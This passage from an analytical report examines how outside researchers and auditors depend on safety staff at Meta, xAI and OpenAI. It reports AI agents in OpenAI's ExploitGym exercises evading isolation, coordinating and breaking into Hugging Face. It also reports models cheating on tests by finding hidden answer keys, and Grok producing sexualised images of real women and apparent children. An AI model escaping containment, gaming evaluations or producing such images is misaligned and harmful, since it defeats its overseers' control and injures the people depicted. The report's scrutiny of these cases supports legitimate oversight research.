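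In May 2024, Geurkink's Coalition surveyed people affected by the closure. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, reports 36 responses from 34 organisations, with 32 respondents expecting harm to their work. Eleven had applied to the Content Library and four had got in, although some of the other seven may still have been waiting. Iyer does not say how the Coalition recruited respondents. The Coalition opposed the closure, and people with a project at stake had the most reason to answer, so the 32 out of 36 is poor evidence about CrowdTangle's tens of thousands of users. The answers were also predictions, made three months before the closure. The survey is more useful for individual cases, such as the academic institution that planned to stop studying Facebook data and turn to other sources.

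Outsiders did find new allies among the library's developers. Lena Frischlich of the University of Southern Denmark, an early tester, said her group's discussions with them led to changes, including the comments feature and the option to download some subsets of the data. Her account fits the view that inside staff help outsiders, but only testers Meta had picked got that help.

### The European Commission's case

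Meta said it was replacing CrowdTangle partly to meet the data-access rules of the Digital Services Act. The European Commission doubted this, and on 30 April 2024 it opened formal proceedings against Meta, in part because the company was closing CrowdTangle without an "adequate replacement" shortly before several European elections. Meta added a CrowdTangle dashboard for each EU country but kept to its closing date.

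On 24 October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the procedures for requesting data may be burdensome, and researchers often end up with partial or unreliable data. This finding is compatible with the Commission's favourable mention of Facebook and Instagram in its decision against X, because the complaint against Meta concerns procedure and data quality, not price.

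Meta rejected the finding. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză Meta şi TikTok de încălcarea legislaţiei digitale europene* quotes Meta spokesperson Ben Walters as saying that the company had changed its data access tools since the law took effect and was confident that they complied. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

On 30 November 2026 the Commission settled other parts of the case by accepting binding commitments from Meta to simplify how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. Meta has four months to carry them out. The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers' access. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, an inquiry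 continues into whether Meta provides a tool that lets outsiders monitor elections in real time, as CrowdTangle did before it closed. More than two years after that closure, the Commission has not fined Meta over researchers' access or announced a remedy.

### Whether CrowdTangle closed because it embarrassed Facebook

There is a good deal of evidence that Meta's leaders closed CrowdTangle because they disliked what it showed. If they did, the team's break-up was a result of that dislike, and keeping the team would not have saved anything.

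In 2020 Kevin Roose of the New York Times, with Giglietto's help, set up an automated Twitter account that listed the US pages whose link posts drew the most engagement on Facebook each day. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly filled the list. Diplomatic Courier's *Disinformation research is about to get harder* describes how an article in The Economist prompted an email chain among executives with the subject line "The trouble with CrowdTangle". One complaint was that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". Some executives asked whether publishing reach would correct this impression. Silverman warned that it could make things worse, because misleading articles had some of the greatest reach.

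Brian Boland, the vice president whose portfolio had included CrowdTangle, left in November 2020. According to Gizmodo, he told the New York Times that senior leaders did not want to "make the data available for others to do the hard work". Boland and Silverman were critics of the company by the time they spoke publicly, but the executives wrote the emails before the break-up.

Meta gives other reasons. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said CrowdTangle "only measures a narrow cake slice of a cake slice" because it could not show reach. That is a fair criticism of a list based on engagement, and Meta added view counts to the new library. But the criticism does not explain why Meta would bar most newsrooms from a more accurate tool, or remove direct links to public posts. Clegg also said CrowdTangle "was built for a wholly different purpose." Marwick, whom Facebook's staff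 had trained to use the tool for research, called this a "retcon", a rewriting of history. The legal reason looks weak after the Commission's finding. Privacy might account for some of the limits on exports, and Bloomberg reported that the company was looking for a "privacy-safe" replacement.

Cost does not explain the break-up well, because it came the year before Meta's 2022 layoffs. Embarrassment explains more of the record than any of the company's own reasons. For example, it explains why Meta excluded journalists, who had written the unwelcome stories. As at Twitter, allies inside the company had influence only while senior people backed them, and Boland lost the argument despite being senior.

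Embarrassment explains the closure better than it explains the decline before it. Meta kept the tool open between 2021 and 2024, but it became less useful to outsiders because sign-ups were paused and repairs were not made, both as a direct result of the loss of staff. A company that wants less scrutiny can achieve much of that without announcing it, by moving people to other jobs.

### The Trusted Partner programme

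Outsiders also lost contacts at Meta. Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations a separate channel for reporting dangerous posts and accounts. In February 2023 it had 465 members in 122 countries, from small groups in war zones to international human rights bodies, which together sent about 1,000 reports a month. The reports concerned death threats, hacked accounts, incitement to violence and the accounts of people in detention. Under one policy, Meta removes false rumours that its expert partners judge likely to lead to violence. Partners resemble invited auditors, although they mostly examine users' posts rather than Meta's own systems.

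Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, belongs to the programme and has received money from Meta for other work. In 2021 it proposed reviewing the programme jointly with Meta, which agreed but withdrew in 2022. Meta also declined to tell its partners that Internews was continuing alone. *Safety at Stake* (2023), the Internews review, therefore draws on 24 organisations that Internews already knew, about 5% of the programme's partners. Meta objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture. The objection is sound, but Meta could have helped to enlarge the sample.

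Nearly all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for some replies, and nearly all had sent reports that got only an automatic receipt. On 21 June 2022, Internews itself reported posts inciting violence against LGBT people. It received an answer 232 days later, on 8 February 2023. Meta had decided to leave the posts up. After Russia's invasion, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during the Tigray war.

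Internews blames the slow and missing replies on staffing. It calls the programme significantly understaffed, says recent layoffs made matters worse, and cites Ukraine as proof that Meta can answer quickly when it assigns enough people. Its evidence on the layoffs is thin, because it had noticed the problems since at least 2018, before the 2022 cuts, and it writes only that it "understands" the cuts affected the programme. Meta would not say how many people worked on the programme full time, only that more than 50 across two departments were involved. It attributed the worst delays to the pandemic. Almost all the partners agreed that replies had become somewhat faster since 2021. Some reports may have been lost because Meta accepted email only from registered addresses and did not tell people who wrote from other addresses that their messages had failed.

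Internews is more convincing on individual contacts. Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best results skipped the official channel, or added to it, by messaging somebody they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. Some had a personal contact reverse a refusal they had received through the channel. One partner, reading about the layoffs, thought of writing to Mark Zuckerberg to say "please do not fire this man!" Another had often got no answer from Meta's contact for its country, who came from elsewhere. In 2022 a new contact took over, who understood the local issues and chased reports internally, and both the speed of replies and the share of reports that led to action improved dramatically. Although this is one anonymous account, it is the closest thing in the record to a controlled test of what an inside ally does, because the partner, the country and the channel stayed the same while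 the employee changed.

Some partners also feared that Meta policy employees who dealt with their governments could see who had reported government supporters. Others recalled Meta staff describing the connection to the company as a "privilege". Internews recommended that Meta assign every partner a named contact, so that help would no longer depend on whom a partner knew.

Meta's own figures contradict the simple explanation that layoffs slowed its replies to partners. Meta published them after the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, took up a case from Haiti in which the company had needed eight days to act on a partner's report of a video calling for a lynching. *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) compares the second quarters of 2022 and 2024.

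| | Q2 2022 | Q2 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Median time to a final reply | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Pieces sent on for policy review | over 40 | over 600 |

The median reply got faster over this period, even though it includes the 2022 layoffs and the volume of reports quadrupled. Meta chose the measures and nobody outside the company has checked them, but they agree with what Internews's partners said about the trend. The median can hide the cases that matter most. About a fifth of cases still took more than five days in 2024, and one of Internews's partners estimated in 2023 that something like 20% of its reports took weeks or got no answer. Reports that need a policy specialist grew fifteenfold. Any harm from staff cuts should appear first in those reports, but Meta has not published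 their reply times separately.

### Fewer people and more automation

In 2026 Meta began replacing reviewers on a much larger scale. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that AI already handled half of content review and that Meta wanted to raise the share to 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same report, limits the target to some types of content and adds that layoffs had begun, especially among outside contractors. A year earlier, Meta had planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews that employees carry out before new features launch, according to internal documents described in Mediafax's *Inteligență artificială în locul oamenilor*.

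*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises what employees told the Guardian about the results in November 2026. They said that "skeleton teams" remained, some with two-thirds or half of their former staff. One employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem before discovering that they no longer existed. Another said it was now much harder to reach anybody able to help, especially in a complicated case, even for someone who knows a person at Meta. The partners who had relied on WhatsApp in 2023 were using such personal contacts. The employees are unnamed and offer only a handful of impressions, but they have better means of finding a team at Meta than an organisation in Ethiopia does.

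Meta denied that its moderation was failing. It said that in its latest tests the new AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. In *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026), Meta says it is trying out systems that cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online. It previously covered about 80 languages. The claim that AI makes fewer mistakes is plausible, because human reviewers had often done badly. One Internews partner had explained to Meta that "go kiss him", written about a named person, meant "go kill him" in the local context, and Meta still took no action. Meta says it did not use automation to assess partners' reports at that time, so people made that mistake.

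An automated system that makes fewer mistakes on average still does not give outsiders someone who will answer them when it is wrong. The employees' main complaint about the AI was that it misses nuance, particularly outside English, and Meta recruited its partners to supply that kind of knowledge. Outsiders also still find things that the automated systems miss. After news reports in 2026 about Instagram advertisements in India that broke the rules against child exploitation, Meta said its systems had already caught several of them, and then removed more after investigating.

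The same pattern appears in disputes over banned accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears users' complaints under EU law, asked Meta for the relevant content in more than 4,600 account-ban cases in the year to March 2026 and received it in fewer than 100. Other platforms often failed to supply content too, and the Centre did not link the failures to staff cuts. *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, a BBC story published by MyJoyOnline, reports that Meta frequently overturned bans when the BBC raised individual cases.

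## xAI: a very small safety team examined from outside

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build the chatbot Grok, never had many safety staff to lose. Campaigners, journalists and testing groups have examined Grok closely all the same, mostly by using the public product. The case therefore gives some idea of how far uninvited auditors can get when a company has hardly anyone for them to talk to. xAI bought X in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026.

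### Two or three people

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, says that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people doing similar work. The figure for xAI comes from two anonymous sources, and the company did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions. It excludes X's safety teams and the senior staff in charge of product safety and model behaviour, so xAI's broader in-house safety staff was somewhat larger.

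Norman Mu, who led xAI's safety team, wrote in a farewell post on X that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework, first several rounds of safety training, and first model cards, which are public documents that describe a model's tests and limits. Outside auditors usually start from model cards, and xAI had been slow to provide them. It released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

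Days before that release, Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour on X, shortly after Musk announced an improved version. Members of Congress then wrote to ask xAI what safety testing it did before updating Grok (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office). At a company with an external-testing lead, an outside evaluator could have asked that person directly.

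Two people told the Post that X's safety teams, despite having access to the company's own staff and message channels, struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. A university researcher with the same concerns would presumably have done no better.

### The departures

In early December 2025 three senior employees announced that they were leaving. The Intelligibberish blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies them as Mu, Vincent Stark (head of product safety) and Alex Chen (who led personality and model behaviour), and says none of them gave a reason. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, followed on 10 February 2026. He thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team. By then six of xAI's twelve founders had left, and the exact reasons are unclear, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, stayed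 on as an outside safety adviser, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026).

Former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge were much harsher. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* includes the remark "Safety is a dead org at xAI." The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes another: "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." The source of that remark said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model.

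The signed farewell posts and the anonymous criticism are both hard to trust. People who sign their posts have reasons to be polite, and several of those who left were starting companies with money from the SpaceX merger. Anonymous critics can be frank, but nobody can check what they saw or whether they hold a grudge. Both accounts are at least consistent on one point, that the people who had run safety at xAI had left by mid-February 2026. Musk described the wider departures as a restructuring to improve "speed of execution", and wrote that a company's structure "must evolve just like any living organism".

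### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and came to lead research tooling for post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a trained model behaves. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, alleging that he was fired for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) carries the Reuters account.

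Kim says he repeatedly warned that Grok lacked guardrails and could help people make weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the warnings and told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". In mid-September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders, Ba allegedly fired him. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports a further allegation that Ba misrepresented figures for a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing required by European Union rules. If that happened, outsiders would have had almost no way to notice it.

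No court has tested these claims, and a suit filed in the week of a record share sale puts unusual pressure on the defendant. Kim's October 2025 post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, was cheerful and praised the systems his team had built, but this is weak evidence against him because few people attack an employer when they leave. A planned presentation should have left slides and calendar entries, so that claim is fairly easy to check.

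xAI and SpaceX did not comment when Kim sued. The nearest thing to an answer came at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October 2026, where Kim testified. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government relations at SpaceX, said she did not know about his dismissal. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, afterwards accused her of lying under oath. Madrid may simply not have known, though her employer had been a defendant for four months.

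Kim's account also conflicts with the anonymous ones. He says Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him, while The Verge's source blames Musk. If Kim is right, the executive responsible for safety was the main obstacle to it, so an outside auditor's obvious contact at xAI would have been the wrong person to approach.

### Musk's case against safety departments

When critics pointed out that xAI's safety team had left, Musk replied in February 2026 that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI. In his view, separate safety teams are fake and powerless, and companies keep them to reassure outsiders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who thinks the safety situation at xAI is "quite bad", reports the reply in his blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

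There is a good argument for leaving safety to the engineers who build a system instead of a separate department. The engineers know the system best and can change it the same day, whereas a reviewer in another department hears of a problem late and then has to persuade somebody to fix it. A separate department also makes it easy for engineers to treat safety as other people's work. If the department cannot stop a launch, the company gets a reputation for caution without having to be cautious. Musk could fairly cite Twitter's ethics team, nearly all of which he dismissed in 2022, because it had influence only while Twitter's executives backed it. Kim's complaint also supports his case. According to the complaint, Ba would rather have released an unsafe model than a poorly performing one, until Musk "had to intervene". An owner who cares about safety can quickly make changes that a safety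 team might fail to bring about.

The arrangement needs engineers who can object without risk, and Kim alleges that he lost his job for objecting. He worked on training tools, outside the safety team, so he is the kind of employee Musk's principle depends on. The arrangement also needs leaders who act on objections. X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images, according to the Post, and the company released the tools anyway.

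Outside auditors face a more basic difficulty. A researcher needs a particular person to send a finding to, and if following it up is no one's job, it competes with an engineer's other work that week. Work meant to reassure outsiders can also have substance. Mu's model cards, for example, gave them claims they could check.

xAI itself did not stick to the principle. After the image scandal of January 2026 it tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team and advertised new safety-focused jobs, including one for a manager to deal with law enforcement. Another advert, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, was for a post in Bastrop, Texas.

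### Counting the images

In December 2025 xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Users began asking Grok to undress real women in pictures. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so outsiders could count them without the company's help.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds. A researcher who followed the Grok account on X for 24 hours estimated that it generated more than 6,000 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour. Bloomberg published this estimate, and Ars Technica repeated it in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*.

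The Center's total works out to roughly 11,000 images an hour, nearly twice the researcher's rate. Both counts are estimates that cover different periods and use different definitions, so a gap of that size is not surprising. Siddiqui and colleagues do not describe how the Center sampled or classified the images, and the figure for children rests on judgements of apparent age. The finding would be grave even if the true totals were a tenth as large. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", a narrower category than the Center counted.

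Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Grok directly for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), covering the app, the website and the account on X. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised the age checks and content moderation.

California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all quickly opened investigations, the Commission's coming days after the Center published its estimate. Unlike the researchers, these bodies can demand internal documents, so the uninvited audits may lead to access that xAI would never have granted voluntarily.

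Faults went unfixed for a long time, however. Users had been complaining since at least June 2025 that Grok undressed women in photographs, and one post about it that month drew more than 27 million views. A former employee who worked on the image generator told the Post that they had often seen such requests since that spring, and guessed that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying users. X then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but only where the law forbids such images, and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. Users in the United States could still make such images in the app afterwards.

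Those partial fixes came about seven months after the viral complaint. Twitter, which had an ethics team working on the problem, took eight months to change its photo cropping. The comparison makes xAI look better than it should, because Twitter spent half of that time on a study, while xAI made the faulty tool available to far more people. Publicity may also have put less pressure on xAI than it did on Twitter. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December.

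### Testing by invitation

Much less is on record about testing that xAI agreed to. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI said they would give the US government early access to new models, according to a headline that Claims Journal links to. METR included xAI's published safety policy in a December 2025 comparison of such policies. But xAI is not among the four companies in METR's 2026 pilot, and neither METR nor xAI appears to have said why. METR may not have asked, xAI may have refused, or a safety team of two or three may have struggled to host an evaluation, though the company was hiring by 2026.

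xAI also stays outside the Frontier Model Forum, through which six rivals share information about threats. Musk nonetheless wants more outside scrutiny of a particular kind. In July 2026 he proposed that leading developers give each other a week or two of early access to new models, and that the government step in only if a company fails to fix a problem that others have flagged. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, quotes his view that "competitors can keep each other honest" and his doubt that officials understand the technology well enough to judge a release.

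Rival engineers would have the skill that a small non-profit may lack, and a commercial reason to look hard. The same commercial interest would give them a reason to exaggerate what they found, or to go easy on xAI in return for the same treatment. The Forum's members do not share unreleased models even with each other, and the reviewers would still need an ally inside xAI.

### Do small teams go with worse results?

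If safety staff make models safer, companies with tiny safety teams should do badly in outside tests, and Grok usually has. *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, lists eight companies' results on a Stanford benchmark that scores models from 0 to 1 on four groups of risks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to defeat four models' safeguards. The other two tests measure how often AI agents cheat, for instance by finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the figures from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

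| Test | Grok | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| HELM AIR, November 2025 (higher is better) | Grok-4: 0.40, the lowest of eight | GPT-5 0.93; Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.90; Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.74 |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Grok 4.5: one of the two weakest of four | Gemini 3.1 Pro also weak; Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol far stronger |
| CheatBench, October 2026 (lower is better) | 78% | Gemini 75%; DeepSeek 75%; Claude Opus 5.5 11% |
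| Gray Swan, December 2026, 25 scenarios (lower is better) | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%; GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% |

Four testers using different methods put Grok at or near the bottom, which is decent evidence that it is weak on these measures. One of the four, the Center for AI Safety, has awkward ties to xAI. Its director, Hendrycks, advises xAI, and Kim became the center's president just before he sued the company. The other three results don't depend on the center's.

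Team size is a much weaker explanation. Google is presumably among the rivals with dozens of safety staff, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok in Gray Swan's scenarios. In the same tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best on a different test, which measures how easily hidden instructions hijack a model.

The figure of two or three people describes 2025, so it also may not apply to Grok 4.7, which came out after the departures and after xAI had begun to hire again. Nobody outside the company knows how many safety staff xAI had when it trained that model.

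How a company trains its models probably matters more than how many people it employs to check them. The UK's AI Security Institute studied cheating in cyber-security tests and concluded that the behaviour is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", The Decoder reports. Those techniques include alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers want. Safety staff sometimes do that work, as Mu's team did at xAI, so a larger team could still help indirectly. But Musk also wanted an edgier and less restricted chatbot from the start. That preference may lead an owner to hire few safety staff and to ask for a model that refuses less, so it could explain both the small team and the poor scores.

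Gray Swan's tracker also cannot show whether a small safety team makes auditors' work harder, because it measures how models behave, not how companies respond. To show that, Gray Swan would have to publish the dates when it told each developer about a fault and when the developer fixed it.

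## OpenAI: reorganised safety teams and the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had far more safety staff than xAI and has repeatedly reorganised them. Between May 2024 and early 2026 it dissolved three teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and by one account it dissolved a fourth in July 2026. That month it also invited three outside researchers into its offices to study how its own AI agents had broken into another company, and it later showed them more than a thousand unedited records of the agents' reasoning. The timing is odd if outsiders depend on safety teams for access.

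### Three teams that ended and a fourth in dispute

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than the people in charge of them. It published its first results that December, in a paper on a method that might let humans supervise such systems, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike, who joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic, complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products".

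Other safety researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He estimated that about 16 remained by August 2024. His count covers several teams, and he had resigned over the company's approach to safety, but nobody has published a better estimate.

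Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a policy group that advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. He left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the group's members to other teams. In a farewell essay quoted by Fortune (2024), he warned that companies have reasons to cut corners, partly because it is hard to verify how safe their systems are. He said he wanted more freedom to publish. Brundage has since become one of the main advocates of outside auditing, and the 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues came out of that work.

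Mission Alignment, set up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, was the smallest of the four, with about seven people. It explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and did not test models. OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and gave its members other jobs. Achiam became chief futurist, then left the company that summer.

Preparedness did the work most like that of outside testers. From late 2023 it measured whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping control, and designed countermeasures. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Adnkronos' Italian summary of the Financial Times report on the team's disbanding, says its last leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February 2026.

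| Team | Work | How it ended | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | controlling AI more capable than humans | dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders resigned | other research groups; Leike to Anthropic |
| AGI Readiness | advice on preparing for AGI | dissolved in October 2024 when its leader left | other teams; Brundage to independent work on auditing |
| Mission Alignment | explaining the company's mission | dissolved in early 2026 | other teams; Achiam became chief futurist, then left |
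| Preparedness | measuring catastrophic risks and designing safeguards | dissolved in late July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | senior staff in existing teams, by subject; Scandinaro to work on self-improving AI |

### What happened to Preparedness

OpenAI began reorganising its safety teams in 2026 before anyone outside the company knew about the break-in. On 10 July, Wired reported a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had already placed its safety staff under a research lead once in the previous two years.

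In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior people in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the company presented the change as streamlining ahead of its stock-market listing. Calcalist noted that the change came days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

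"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson added that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides describe the same arrangement. Constantin had first written up the story without asking OpenAI for comment, and later said that this was a mistake. Engadget called the change "staff cuts", but Constantin found no sign that anybody had lost a job.

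The dispute is mostly about what to call a team whose work continues under several leads. Settling it would require knowing whether the group still has its own head and whether anyone in it assesses all of a model's risks together. OpenAI's statement named Jain, who runs safety as a whole, and did not mention Scandinaro. That evidence favours the Financial Times's position, though the change appears to have been a reorganisation, not a layoff.

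The reorganisation would affect outside testers mainly when a question crosses subjects. A tester who wants to know whether a model could break into a laboratory's computers and then help misuse what it found there now has to ask two leads, and neither may feel responsible for the answer. The new arrangement does place the leads closer to the engineers, which is the best argument for Musk's approach at xAI. Which effect is larger depends on who answers outsiders' requests, and OpenAI did not specify that in its statement.

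### Testing time before releases

Before these changes, outside testers had complained about how little time they got. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had months, and one said they had six. Some testers of o3, which was about to be released, had less than a week. Heidecke defended the company's balance between speed and thoroughness.

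METR also said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. This was the evaluation in which METR complained of limited information about the model. Too little time, like too little information, makes a dangerous model look safer.

Heidecke's department and Preparedness were both intact in April 2025, but OpenAI still put its testers under time pressure because it wanted to ship models quickly. Outside evaluators' access also improved without a new team. When METR evaluated GPT-5 that August, OpenAI let METR read some of the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model.

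### The break-in and the invitation

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, through a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and off the internet, but a large group found a way to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

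OpenAI disclosed the attack later that month. On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, and the next day it agreed terms with OpenAI to study this one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August.

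The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all and could study the records only there. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they needed for the analysis and valued at roughly $400,000. The "no payment" rule does not cover this support, which would have been the hardest part of the arrangement to replace because that is a large sum for a non-profit to find.

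OpenAI set the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from its last week. Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercises themselves had encouraged the misbehaviour. METR's proposal had asked for much more, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes.

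| What METR's proposal asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| How the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together | Allowed, with unredacted records of the agents' reasoning |
| The chance to run the models involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers |
| Whether the behaviour came from the way the model was trained | Out of scope |
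| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other conditions | Out of scope |
| Whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern | Out of scope |

The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They always allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their engagement in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

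### Six days in three visits

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but there were three visits in the end. Each return followed a draft in which the investigators had written down what they could not establish, which is instructive for anyone negotiating access.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80 at first, then about 285 | Little with confidence. The full archive of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
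| 5–6 August | about 285 | The set held only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | The set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board |

After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that they did not know how it had chosen the records. On 3 August they proposed a broader set, but said they could continue with the existing one if they were free to describe its gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set, which was faster. During the second visit, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. They reported this in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, found that the set covered roughly 30%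 of the activity, and on 12 August invited them back to see a fuller set.

The prospect of a published gap seems to have persuaded OpenAI where a direct request had not. But OpenAI's own investigation was still going on, and it may simply have collected more evidence by mid-August. Either way, a team that left after two days would have published conclusions drawn from less than a third of the evidence. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes Cotra as saying that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. Some of the most important points, such as how the agents had organised themselves, became clear to them only on the last day.

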